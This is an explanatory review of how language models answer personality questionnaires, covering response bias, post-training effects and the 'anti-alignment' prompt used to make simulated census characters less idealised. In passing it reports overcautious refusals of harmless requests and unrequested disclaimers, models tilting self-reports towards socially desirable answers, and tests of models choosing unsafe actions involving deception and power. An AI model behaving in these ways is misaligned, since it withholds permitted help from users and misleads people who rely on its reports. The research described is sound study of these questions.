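On a scale from 1 to 5, the midpoint, m, is 3. θ is the respondent's level of the trait on that scale, so a very agreeable respondent might have a θ of 4.5. The keying, k, is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Response bias, b, is positive for a yea-sayer and negative for a nay-sayer. The noise is variation specific to a single answer, and it averages out over many items.

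The trait pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while response bias pushes them in the same direction. The average raw answers, before any reversal, are therefore:

forward mean = θ + b

reverse mean = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting the second line from the first removes b, and adding the two lines removes θ. This gives an estimate of each part:

θ = m + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

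b = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − m

Suppose two models complete an agreeableness scale with a midpoint of 3. Model A averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 1.6 on the reverse-keyed ones. Half the difference is 1.3, so its trait score is 3 + 1.3 = 4.3. Half the sum is 2.9, so its response bias is 2.9 − 3 = −0.1. Model A agrees with the kind statements and disagrees with the unkind ones. Model B averages 4.0 and 3.6, which gives a trait score of 3.2 and a response bias of +0.8. It agrees with the kind statements almost as much as Model A does, but it also agrees with the unkind ones.

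| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer, forward-keyed items | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Mean answer, reverse-keyed items | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Trait (θ) | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Response bias (b) | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Agreeableness from forward-keyed items only | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Agreeableness from reverse-keyed items only | 4.4 | 2.4 |

The two models would get about the same agreeableness score if only the forward-keyed items were counted, but their scores would differ by two points if only the reverse-keyed items were.

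Most questionnaires mix the two kinds of item, and the mixture determines how much response bias remains in the ordinary score. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the score is θ + b(1 − 2p), so the bias cancels out when p is one half. About 42 per cent of the bias remains on the neuroticism scale of Johnson's 120-item questionnaire, where 7 of the 24 items are reverse-keyed. Model B's bias of +0.8 would raise its neuroticism score by a third of a point, while a nay-sayer's bias of −0.8 would lower its score by the same amount and make it look calmer than it is. Yea-saying therefore cannot explain why GLM-4's characters scored so low on this scale, but nay-saying could explain part of it.

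### How the models differed from people

To find out which part varies more between respondents, Meyer and colleagues correlated the forward means with the reverse means. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in response bias, both means are high or both are low, and the correlation is positive. The signs for people and models were opposite on every trait:

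| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,993 people | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.82 |
| All 56 models | +0.73 | +0.64 | +0.81 | +0.61 | +0.68 |
| 51 models, without constant responders | +0.63 | +0.57 | +0.74 | +0.55 | +0.59 |

The last row leaves out five models that gave the same number in reply to every item.

The share of systematic variation that comes from response bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation. That share is 81 to 90 per cent for the models, depending on the trait, and 9 to 16 per cent for people. Without the five constant responders, the models' share is about 78 to 87 per cent. These percentages are calculated from the correlations, so they add no independent evidence.

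The figure of 81 to 90 per cent comes from a panel made up largely of small models, and it may well be too high for the chatbots that most people use. Of the 56 models, 46 are open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and about half of those have no more than 7.5 billion. Among the 46, response bias fell only slightly with size. The other ten, proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI, including GPT-5.4, were less biased. Their typical response bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice the median person's on openness and extraversion, and lay in between on neuroticism. Their forward and reverse means still correlated positively, though less strongly than in the open-weight models, and ten models are too few for a firm estimate.

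Older chat models mostly leaned towards agreeing with questionnaire items. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, compared three models with about a million people on a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. They measured "agree bias", the score from forward-keyed items minus the score from reverse-keyed items, which equals twice b. Agree bias was 0.6 for GPT-4 and as high as 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so b was about 0.3 for GPT-4 and up to 0.75 for the other two. The human average was close to zero.

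In the 2026 panel, by contrast, some models lean towards the top of the scale and others towards the bottom. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found the same split outside personality testing, with some current models strongly favouring "yes" in yes-or-no questions and others strongly favouring "no". Meyer and colleagues also found that a model's response bias keeps much the same direction and size across the scales of one questionnaire. The bias is a stable habit, but it varies too much between models to count as ordinary yea-saying.

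### A lean that all models share

None of this rules out a common positive bias, for two reasons that are easy to miss.

The method counts social desirability as part of the trait, because flattering but consistent answers produce a high trait estimate (θ) and a response bias estimate (b) near zero. Meyer and colleagues therefore argue that social desirability cannot be the source of the response bias they found.

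Second, the correlations and percentages measure differences between models, so they don't measure a lean that every model shares. For example, three models could all have an agreeableness trait of 4.5 but response biases of −0.4, 0 and +0.4. Their forward means would be 4.1, 4.5 and 4.9, and their reverse means would be 1.1, 1.5 and 1.9. The correlation between the two sets of means would be +1, and response bias would account for 100 per cent of the variation between the models. Yet all three would describe themselves as far more agreeable than the average person, who scores around 3.7 on a comparable scale. The correlation would still be +1 if the trait were 3.0 in all three.

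Differences between models may also explain little of the variation in scores. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families and found that differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variance. Four of the five traits correlated with one another at 0.92 or above, so they effectively formed one trait. Even an accurate breakdown of the differences between models would then leave out most of what they have in common.

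Meyer and colleagues' results therefore cast doubt on rankings of models by personality. If one model scores 0.3 points higher than another on agreeableness, the most likely reason is that the two use the answer scale differently and the questionnaire has not fully corrected for this. To find out whether models as a group describe themselves too favorably, researchers need to compare the models' average trait score with the human average.

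### Why the models cluster near the midpoint

Meyer and colleagues report that the models' trait estimates cluster near the midpoint of the scale on all five traits, which counts against a strong common lean. People usually rate themselves somewhat above the midpoint for agreeableness and conscientiousness, so a typical model in this panel would look slightly less agreeable and conscientious than a typical person.

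A trait estimate near 3 can mean that a model describes a moderate character, or that its answers hardly describe anything. A model that gives the same answer to every item scores exactly 3, and random answers also average 3. This is why the five constant responders are at the midpoint, and other small models that only partly follow the content of the items will be close to it. Little can be inferred from their scores about how a more capable model describes itself.

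The test format also makes a strong lean less likely. Meyer and colleagues put each item in a fresh chat, and GPT-4 gave its least flattering answers under that condition in Salecha and colleagues' experiment. The clustering may therefore result partly from asking one item at a time.

Other direct comparisons with people do show a lean. According to Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, published in November 2026, seven models, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than 70 people did. The study is small, but it mostly tests models that people use as chatbots, and it compares averages, which is the right comparison for this question.

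The disagreement should be fairly easy to resolve because Meyer and colleagues have published their cleaned data. Other researchers can compare the average trait scores of the ten proprietary models with those of the 20,993 people. They can also check whether the open-weight models described themselves more favorably in a second version of the test, where earlier items stayed visible. Until then, the midpoint result is good evidence that a strong positive bias is not universal among instruction-tuned models, but weak evidence about the most capable ones.

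### What contradictory answers can mean

Reverse-keyed items expose contradictions but do not identify their cause. Model B's response bias could come from misread items rather than a habit of agreeing, as could the halving of GPT-4's shift under reversed wording. If Model B did misread items, the forward-keyed half of its profile might still be sound.

Meyer and colleagues tested one version of the misreading explanation, based on the fact that language models handle negations such as "not" unreliably. Reverse-keyed items often contain negations, so they repeated the analysis using only reverse-keyed items without them. The correlations changed by between −0.03 and +0.08. Trouble with negation is therefore not the main cause, although a model can misread an item for other reasons.

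Some apparent contradictions may be accurate. A chatbot has no body and never goes out, so it could truthfully deny both that it loves large parties and that it avoids crowds. The equation would count those two low answers as nay-saying. This is a concern for questionnaires written for people. Zierahn and colleagues found that the human items did not describe language models adequately, whereas items adapted for models could.

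Models seem to give fewer contradictory answers when the items describe what assistants do. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote items about habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. About half the rating items were reverse-keyed. In the final questionnaire, the gap between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items was at most 0.22 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.6 for the imaginary Model B. Better-suited items may be one reason, but Contreras also kept only the items that best fitted the statistical structure, which may have removed some of the contradictory ones. In addition, two of the five scales ended up with few reverse-keyed items, and the panel included more large commercial models.

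The equation also treats all items as equally easy to agree with. But almost everyone rejects a harsh statement such as "Dislike myself", including people with no general tendency to say no, so a scale with many such statements gives every respondent a negative b. This barely affects the correlations, because it shifts all respondents alike, but it makes a single model's raw b hard to interpret without human figures for the same items.

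### Differences that survive

Response bias does not account for every difference between models. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) and found that one dimension explained 47.1 per cent of the variance in scores. Models at one end agreed more with statements about inner experience, such as feeling overwhelmed, and less with statements that people find socially desirable. GPT-5.4-Pro was at the opposite extreme, and the ordinary GPT-5.4 was near the middle.

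If models only had a habit of using one end of the scale, their answers would not depend on what the statements said. The result suggests that models differ in how strongly they tend to give desirable answers, and Meyer and colleagues' method would count that difference as trait. But human ratings of what the statements meant, including how desirable they were, explained only 22.1 per cent of the variation in how closely each statement followed the dimension. Plisiecki and colleagues did not separate out response bias, so it may account for some of the rest.

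In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) separated scale habits from other differences between models, using a task without any self-description. Ten open-weight models rated more than 100,000 words for qualities such as morality, concreteness and emotional tone. After removing each model's general tendency to give high or low ratings, they found that 16.9 per cent of the variance still came from models judging particular words differently. Models evidently can differ in stable ways that have nothing to do with the answer scale, but personality questionnaires seem to be a poor way of finding those differences.

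### What to check in a reported profile

A scale with few reverse-keyed items cannot separate a trait from response bias, so the keying of each scale is the first thing to look up. The Eysenck neuroticism scale on which many models looked anxious in Russian has no reverse-keyed items. On a mixed scale, the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items should be scored separately. If the two scores differ by 0.6 points, a difference of 0.2 between two models means very little, even if the total is balanced, because it is unclear which set of items describes the models better.

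High reliability does not replace this check. Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, and treat values above about 0.8 as a sign that a scale measures one thing. Meyer and colleagues calculated it for 29 personality and risk-taking measures. On measures with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models scored 0.85 to 0.96, because a model that tends to choose high numbers does so on every item. On balanced measures the consistency nearly disappeared, and on one task alpha fell to −0.52. Across all 29 measures, the share of reverse-keyed items had a correlation of −0.95 with the models' consistency, compared with −0.41 in people.

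To show that models describe themselves too favorably, a study has to compare their scores with the human average on the same items, because the average person does not score at the midpoint of the scale. It also matters whether the study presented the items one at a time or as a whole questionnaire, and whether it tested small open-weight models or the chatbots that the claim is about.

A profile that passes these checks may still be unrealistically positive, since social desirability also produces consistent answers. Detecting this bias takes evidence from outside the ratings, or a format such as forced choice, where the respondent picks between statements that sound equally good.

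## Does training for helpfulness and safety cause the bias?

Post-training is the most obvious possible cause of the bias, because developers use it to make models helpful, polite and harmless. Bai and colleagues assumed it was the cause when they wrote their anti-alignment prompt. Comparisons between base models and the assistants made from them show that post-training changes personality scores, often by a lot, and usually raises agreeableness. The results for calmness are much less clear, and none of the comparisons isolates the part of the training that is responsible.

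### How training could lead to a flattering profile

The claim that training causes the bias has three steps. The first is instruction tuning, where most example replies sound like someone patient, polite and competent. If imitating that voice causes the bias, personality scores should have changed by the end of instruction tuning, and examples in a different voice should produce different scores.

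The second stage is preference training. If raters prefer warm, calm replies, or the reward model that predicts their judgements gives such replies higher rewards, the self-report scores should shift again at this stage. The preferred replies in the training data should also be warmer than the rejected ones.

In the last step, the model answers the questionnaire as its default persona, and statements about kindness and diligence suit a helpful assistant. This can happen even if the training included no personality tests. The explanation predicts higher agreeableness and conscientiousness and lower neuroticism, but makes no definite prediction about extraversion. It also predicts a weaker bias when the model plays someone else, unless the default persona still affects its answers.

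Training can change questionnaire answers. For *More Than Just Style* (2026), researchers trained two versions of each of four models, one towards "Feeling" and the other towards "Thinking", the two poles of a Myers-Briggs scale. With no personality instruction in the prompt, the share of "Feeling" answers rose by 9 to 20 percentage points in the versions trained towards "Feeling" and fell by 4 to 24 points in those trained towards "Thinking". But this training aimed to change personality, so the results don't show whether ordinary post-training has a similar effect.

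### Four pairs of models on TRAIT

The most detailed comparison used models from 2023 and 2024, so it is now mainly of historical interest. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) introduced TRAIT, a test of 8,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question describes a situation, such as a visit to a country fair, and asks what to do. Two of the four options suit a person high in the trait, and the other two suit a person low in it. The score is the percentage of questions on which the model prefers a "high" option, so random choices would score about 50.

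TRAIT measures what a model recommends, so it is not a self-report. It covers the Big Five and the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (low empathy and impulsive thrill-seeking). The table shows each base model's score and then its tuned version's score, each averaged over three prompt wordings.

| Trait | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 7B |
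|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 53.2 → 76.2 | 71.5 → 76.6 | 73.8 → 72.4 | 55.7 → 66.7 |
| Conscientiousness | 75.6 → 81.6 | 86.2 → 88.6 | about 87 → 87.8 | 60.2 → 87.3 |
| Neuroticism | 33.9 → 38.9 | 21.7 → 35.8 | 18.2 → 35.6 | 40.2 → 33.2 |
| Extraversion | 55.1 → 47.2 | 48.4 → 34.6 | 41.3 → 31.7 | 56.1 → 44.5 |
| Openness | 69.2 → 60.4 | 74.9 → 57.7 | 70.6 → 49.3 | 56.7 → 62.1 |
| Psychopathy | 48.1 → 21.4 | 16.9 → 10.6 | 11.9 → 6.9 | 60.1 → 39.2 |
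| Machiavellianism | 42.7 → 29.9 | 20.8 → 18.3 | 23.4 → 15.6 | 49.7 → 24.5 |
| Narcissism | 42.1 → 19.4 | 17.5 → 11.8 | 18.6 → 12.7 | 54.7 → 23.4 |

All three dark traits fell after post-training in every pair, as we would expect if the training causes the bias. Agreeableness rose by 23 points in Llama 2 and 11 in OLMo, but by only 5 in Llama 3, and it fell slightly in Mistral. The base versions of Llama 3 and Mistral already scored above 70 for agreeableness and above 85 for conscientiousness, so much of the desirable pattern was there before post-training. Their agreeableness could still have risen further, since GPT-4 scored 85.5 and Claude 3 Opus 86.7.

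Neuroticism rose by 5 to 17 points in three of the four pairs, contrary to the claim. Lee and colleagues report an average fall of 4.5 points between base and tuned models, but the scores of these four pairs give an average rise of about 7. One reason may be that the test questions ask for advice, and a careful assistant may recommend the option that a worried person would choose. Extraversion fell in every pair, which could have a similar cause if tuned models recommend quieter and safer plans. Together, the changes look more like a shift towards cautious advice than towards traits people admire.

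### Which stage changes the scores

Lee and colleagues also tested Tulu 2, an open assistant built on Llama 2 7B, after each of two stages of post-training. After instruction tuning, it scored 22.8 points higher than the base model on agreeableness, 13.7 points lower on neuroticism and 35.4 points lower on psychopathy. The second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, changed no trait by more than about 3 points.

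Their detailed scores include a second sequence, for Zephyr, an assistant built on Mistral 7B. Instruction tuning left its agreeableness unchanged and raised its neuroticism by 4.9 points. Preference training with DPO then lowered agreeableness by 6.5 points and raised neuroticism by 16.9. Preference training can therefore have a large effect, but in this case it made the model look less agreeable and more anxious. Neither sequence supports the idea that preference training adds further positive bias after instruction tuning.

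The training data help to explain the results for Tulu 2. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to judge whether a text shows a high or low level of a trait, and ran it on the data from both training stages. In the instruction-tuning data, the balance between high and low examples matched the direction of the later change for seven of the eight traits. This fits the first step of the causal claim, but the size of the imbalance matched the size of the change poorly. Openness had by far the most lopsided data but one of the smallest changes. In the preference data, the preferred replies were no more agreeable than the rejected ones, so the second step lacked the difference it depends on. This is only one dataset, and the raters for commercial chatbots may well reward warmth more.

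Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 has the same base model as Tulu 2 but was trained with a different recipe. Both assistants scored 22 to 23 points higher than the base model on agreeableness. On neuroticism, Meta's version scored 5 points higher than the base model, while Tulu 2 scored 12 points lower. The choice of recipe therefore changed the effect on neuroticism but made little difference to the gain in agreeableness.

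### Self-ratings before and after training

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, addressed the question more directly by using a self-report. They gave the 44-item Big Five Inventory to six base models and their tuned versions. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 families and had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered every item 27 times, under three system prompts and three temperatures.

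Han, Kocielnik and colleagues then tested whether a model's trait scores predicted whether it had been tuned. Higher openness, higher agreeableness and lower neuroticism all did, while extraversion and conscientiousness made no significant difference. They describe the coefficients (1.48 for openness, 0.74 for agreeableness and −1.20 for neuroticism) as shifts in standard deviations, but coefficients from a logistic regression are changes in log-odds. With the other traits held equal, a model one standard deviation higher in openness had about 4.4 times the odds of being tuned. For agreeableness the odds roughly doubled, and for neuroticism they fell by 70 per cent. These figures measure how well each trait separates the two groups, not how far training moved the scores. The result for agreeableness was only just significant, and repeated runs cannot make up for having only six pairs of models.

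Training could also change a model's self-ratings without changing its ordinary replies, if the model only learned how an assistant should answer a questionnaire. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared eight open models' questionnaire scores with the probabilities the models gave to ready-made replies to real queries. Ratings from 681 people had linked these replies to particular traits and values. The two methods ranked a model's Big Five traits quite differently, with an average correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.77 between a long and a short version of the same questionnaire. Song and colleagues argue that questionnaire items make the trait being measured obvious, which lets models give socially desirable answers, while ordinary queries contain far fewer cues. This fits the last step of the causal claim, but the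 gap between the scores does not by itself show that training caused it.

Self-ratings and TRAIT give matching results for agreeableness but conflicting results for neuroticism. Tuned models mostly rate themselves as calmer than base models do, yet they choose the anxious option more often on TRAIT. This conflict makes it unlikely that one general change in character explains both results. The self-ratings are more relevant to positive bias in self-reports, and they support the claim that training for helpfulness and safety causes it.

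*MTI* (Jeong, 2026) measured the "temperament" of ten small models on four scales, each from 0 to 1, mostly by scoring what the models did in set scenarios. The ten included only one base model, Llama 3.1 8B, along with its tuned version.

| Scale | What it measures | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactivity | how much replies change when only the setting or wording changes | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Compliance | how often the model gives up an opinion under pressure | 0.00 | 0.50 |
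| Resilience | how well performance holds up under stress | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| Sociality | how much attention replies give to feelings and relationships | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Sociality barely changed, though it should have risen if post-training had made the model warmer. The model became steadier and more willing to give way, which is a form of agreeableness but not the same as kindness. Jeong rightly treats the result as a hypothesis because it comes from a single pair of base and tuned models. The measure is also crude, since it relies largely on counting words such as "support" and "together". Other tuned models scored as high as 0.38 on the same scale, but without their base versions we can't tell whether training caused those scores.

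### Base models are poor respondents

All these comparisons assume that the base model's score is meaningful, but a base model may respond to a questionnaire item with another item, a comment or an unrelated number. Researchers can avoid this by reading the probabilities of the answer letters, as Lee and colleagues did. However, this method yields an answer even if the model has not followed the question.

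Base OLMo's eight TRAIT scores all lie between 40 and 61, close to the 50 that random choices would produce. Its narcissism score fell from 54.7 to 23.4 after tuning, which may mean that training made an unpleasant character pleasant, or that a model that had been guessing started to answer the questions. Prompt wording adds more uncertainty, since the tuned model scored 22.2 and 21.3 for psychopathy under two wordings and 74.0 under the third.

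Guessing also distorts self-ratings. Random answers average 3, which is well below the human averages for agreeableness and openness on the Big Five Inventory. If a base model guesses, any training that teaches it to describe an ordinary person will raise both scores, even without any positive bias. This could partly explain the higher openness and agreeableness that Han, Kocielnik and colleagues found, but not the lower neuroticism, because the human average for that trait is close to 3. Their base models were less consistent than the tuned ones on every Big Five trait except agreeableness, which suggests that guessing was a problem.

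Tuned models have a different weakness in that they often refuse to answer. Lee and colleagues gave standard questionnaires to eight tuned models, which refused about half the items when they could answer freely and more than a quarter when they had to choose an option. Typically, they said that an AI has no personal experiences. If researchers drop the refused items, the base and tuned scores no longer come from the same questions. TRAIT mostly avoids this problem, since its refusal rate was about 3 per cent with free answers and zero with fixed options.

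### What the model learns before post-training

The main rival explanation is that the bias comes from pre-training. People describe themselves favourably in job applications, profiles and biographies, so a model that imitates human text could learn to do the same. The high agreeableness of base Llama 3 and Mistral fits this explanation. It would also explain why models describe invented people favourably, which the assistant's own character explains less directly. However, base models now probably train on many web pages that contain chatbot replies, so a base model with this bias may have learned some of the assistant's style from them.

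Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether pre-training text affects a model's character in *Alignment Pretraining*, a preprint first released in January 2026. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. One version had the ordinary data, and another had most discussion of AI removed. For two more, they added artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, that described AI systems behaving either well or badly in high-stakes situations. They then gave the base models TRAIT with a prompt that began by telling the model it was an AI.

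Training on documents about well-behaved AI lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, compared with training on either the ordinary data or documents about badly behaved AI. Big Five scores hardly differed between versions. All versions then went through the same instruction tuning and DPO, which removed most of the differences in dark-trait scores. A system prompt that described the model as "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" lowered scores for all three dark traits further. Tice and colleagues show these results only in charts, so the exact sizes of the differences are not available.

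This is the clearest evidence that pre-training text can change personality scores, and good evidence that post-training can override much of that change. But the added documents dealt with deception and the pursuit of power, and contained few ordinary self-descriptions. To test whether flattering human self-descriptions cause positive bias, researchers would have to vary the amount of that kind of text and measure Big Five scores.

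Post-training may also work by selecting a character that the base model can already produce. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to a trait, from successive stages of Olmo 3's pre-training and added them to the instruction-tuned model. For one trait, vectors from the first 1.25 trillion tokens had no reliable effect, but vectors from about 3 trillion tokens onwards made the tuned model's text express the trait clearly more strongly. The tuned model therefore still used a representation formed long before instruction tuning. On this view, pre-training supplies the flattering character and post-training makes it the default, so the two explanations are compatible.

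### The assistant role and model size

The word "assistant" in a prompt might also be enough to cause the bias. Texts about assistants tend to describe them as patient and reliable, so a model that takes on the role might describe itself flatteringly without any training in warmth. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues gave base and tuned models the same system prompts, so a difference in labels cannot explain their result. But the label may have little effect on a base model, so post-training might mainly teach the model to adopt the role.

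The effect of the assistant role can depend on associations from pre-training, which evidently aren't always positive. Tice and colleagues also gave their finished models a choice between a safe and an unsafe action in thousands of scenarios. Adding "You are an AI assistant" to the prompt raised the rate of unsafe choices from 35 to 41 per cent in the model pre-trained on ordinary data. The rate stayed at 31 per cent in the model pre-trained on data without discussion of AI.

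Size cannot explain the changes within pairs, since a base model and its tuned version have the same number of parameters. Small models can also score high. Qwen 1.5 7B Chat averaged 83 for agreeableness on TRAIT, only slightly below GPT-4, and Jeong found no link between size and temperament among models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Size could still matter in commercial chatbots, which are much larger and have had far more elaborate post-training. Their developers rarely release the base versions, so outside researchers cannot separate the effects of size from those of post-training.

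### Safety training and helpfulness training

None of these studies separates the effect of safety training from that of helpfulness training. Lee and colleagues suggest that safety training lowers the dark traits, which is plausible, but the models they compared had received both kinds of training. Tice and colleagues also trained every model on both, using the same safety data each time. That data made up about 110,000 of the 2.15 million instruction-tuning examples and about a tenth of the preference pairs.

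The closest evidence for separating the effects of helpfulness and safety comes from prompts. In the scenarios that Tice and colleagues used, changing "an AI assistant" to "a helpful AI assistant" moved the rate of unsafe choices by no more than about 2 percentage points in any of the four main versions. Then adding "honest, and harmless" lowered the rate by 4 to 7 points, so words about safety mattered more than the word "helpful". But these results concern unsafe choices, and prompting is not training, so they do little to explain why a model claims never to worry.

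Safety training can also be too narrow to affect general character. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI made unsafe choices 9 per cent of the time before post-training and 13 per cent afterwards. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to a mismatch between the safety examples, which mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, and the test scenarios, which concerned deception and power. If safety examples do not carry over even to other safety problems, they may have little effect on how tidy or anxious a model rates itself.

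### The missing ablation

There is strong evidence that post-training changes personality scores. The evidence that it makes small open models describe themselves as more agreeable is weaker, because it comes from only six pairs and the result was only just significant. Self-ratings support a drop in neuroticism, but TRAIT results do not, and conscientiousness did not rise significantly in the self-ratings. There is no good evidence that preference training in particular pushes models towards desirable traits. The evidence is weakest for simulated people, where Bai and colleagues used their prompt. None of the studies had a base model and its tuned version play the same described person, so nobody has shown that post-training is what makes such characters too nice.

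An ablation experiment, which removes one part of training at a time, could largely show which part causes the bias. Researchers would train several assistants from the same base model on the same tasks. One would learn from replies in the usual warm voice, and another from replies with the same content in a neutral voice. Others would skip the safety examples or the preference training. If the assistant trained on neutral replies still described itself as unusually kind and calm, the warm examples could not be the main cause. If only the assistant trained without safety examples lost the bias, safety training would be the likely source.

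Each version would need to answer a balanced questionnaire twice, once as itself and once as a set of real people whose own answers are available for comparison. The neutral-voiced assistant matters most because it would follow instructions as well as the others, which avoids the problem of the base model guessing. A university group could afford the experiment. Tice and colleagues put the cost of training one of their models from scratch at about $35,000, and instruction tuning used only about 4 billion tokens, compared with 550 billion for the earlier stages. Their safety examples come from three named public datasets, so they would be easy to leave out.

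## What is anti-alignment prompting, and how well did it work?

Anti-alignment prompting gives a language model permission to be negative when it simulates people. Bai and colleagues developed the idea after GLM-4 turned census records into characters who were too kind, tidy and calm. They suspected that the model's training in good behaviour kept it from playing the characters realistically. They pointed out that a model can present everyone as ideal without having learned that everyone is. If they are right, the model already has a realistic picture of people, and permission to be negative might be enough to bring it out.

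In October 2025, Bai and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 that permission. The distance between the simulated population and real people fell by about 10 per cent. Scores improved on the three traits where they had been too flattering, but got slightly worse on the other two. Most of the bias remained. Changing the characters had a much larger effect, though probably not for the reason Bai and colleagues give.

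### One new instruction, the same 600 people

Each simulated person started as a record from the Adult Income dataset, an extract from the 1994 US census. DeepSeek expanded 600 of these records into full profiles. It then answered Johnson's 120-item questionnaire as each person, in six batches of 20 items at a temperature of 0.7.

Bai and colleagues then compared the characters' average traits in each age group with those of real people. They compared by age because surveys of people find similar age trends in different countries. This let them use survey data from elsewhere, since they had no personality scores for the people in the census.

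The anti-alignment condition used the same 600 profiles and changed only the questionnaire prompt. The new prompt included the instruction "Do not attempt to appear perfect, overly positive, or idealized," followed by a request for the option that truly reflected the response, "even if it is neutral or negative".

Since the profiles stayed the same, any change in the scores must come from how DeepSeek answered, apart from chance. This is the design's best feature, but it also limits what the prompt can achieve, because model-written profiles tend to present bad events in a positive light. In one of GLM-4's profiles, for example, the divorced state employee has come out of her divorce "stronger and more self-reliant". Someone like that can honestly deny disliking herself, so a request for honesty gives her no reason to change her answer.

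### Three gaps narrowed and two widened

The table shows the distance between the simulated and human curves for each trait, where lower is better. The last two rows show the two conditions that used different characters.

| Condition | Neuroticism | Extraversion | Openness | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard profiles | 32.23 | 21.05 | 28.74 | 34.48 | 37.92 | 70.25 |
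| Same profiles, anti-alignment prompt | 26.50 | 24.39 | 30.80 | 29.16 | 30.50 | 63.45 |
| Profiles written as by a novelist | 9.98 | 30.80 | 11.92 | 27.55 | 25.95 | 51.21 |
| Literary characters from Wikidata | 4.85 | 13.77 | 11.07 | 13.23 | 7.28 | 23.75 |

In the GLM-4 study, the distance for one trait is the root-mean-square gap between the characters and real people, which is the square root of the average squared gap across age groups. The DeepSeek figures appear to use the same measure. It doesn't show direction, so a distance of 30 could mean that the characters are far above real people or far below them.

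The total combines the five traits in a similar way, as the square root of the summed squares:

total = √(N² + E² + O² + A² + C²)

For the standard profiles, this is √(32.23² + 21.05² + 28.74² + 34.48² + 37.92²) = √4,934.7, or 70.25. With the anti-alignment prompt, it is √4,026.3, or 63.45, which is 9.7 per cent lower.

That modest figure combines a fall for some traits with a rise for others. The distance for neuroticism, agreeableness and conscientiousness together fell by 18 per cent, from 60.5 to 49.8, while the distance for extraversion and openness together rose by 10 per cent, from 35.6 to 39.3. The prompt therefore worked better against positive bias than the total suggests, but it made the results for extraversion and openness somewhat worse.

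Bai and colleagues write that the prompt partly corrected the steep decline of extraversion and openness with age, which seems to contradict the table. Both can be true if the curves became flatter but also lower. Suppose real people score 50 at every age, and simulated openness falls evenly from 40 in the youngest of six age groups to 10 in the oldest. The distance is about 27. If the prompt changes this to a fall from 25 to 15, the decline is much gentler, but the distance rises to about 30.

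In the results section, they call the effect a "notable improvement", but in the discussion they describe it as limited, with minor shifts in the curves. The second description is more accurate. If the scores are percentiles, as they seem to be, the prompt moved the average character by about 0.2 human standard deviations on agreeableness and neuroticism and 0.3 on conscientiousness, leaving a bias of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations on each. GPT-4's scores moved more than that, by 1.2 standard deviations on average, when Salecha and colleagues changed only the number of items in the prompt. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) later found that prompt framing changed the size of a related bias without removing it.

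### Candour, or a push in one direction?

The instruction mixes a request for honesty with a hint about which answers the researchers want. It asks for the option that truly reflects the response, which favours neither positive nor negative answers. But it warns only against looking too good, and it names neutral and negative answers as acceptable. A model could comply by consulting the profile more carefully, or by shifting every answer towards the less attractive end.

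These two possibilities predict different results. If the prompt made DeepSeek more candid, and its picture of people is realistic, all five traits should have moved towards the human curves. If the prompt generally pushed DeepSeek away from attractive answers, neuroticism should have risen and the other four traits should have fallen. That would improve the match with real people for agreeableness and conscientiousness, which started too high, and for neuroticism, which started too low. It would worsen the match for extraversion and openness if the characters already scored below real people, as many probably did, given how steeply both traits fell with age. The five changes in the table match the second prediction.

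A preference for the middle of the scale could produce much the same pattern. The prompt mentions neutral answers, and the neutral option on this questionnaire is 3. Human averages on the Big Five Inventory are near 3 for neuroticism and near 4 for openness, with conscientiousness and agreeableness in between. If a calm, kind and tidy character starts to choose 3 more often, its neuroticism, agreeableness and conscientiousness scores move towards the human average, while its openness score stays too low or falls further. The population would then look more realistic only because its members gave more neutral answers.

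Bai and colleagues have released their code and data, so other researchers don't need to rerun DeepSeek to count how often it chose 3 under each prompt, or to score forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately. If the scores changed on only one kind of item, the prompt changed how DeepSeek used the scale more than it changed the characters.

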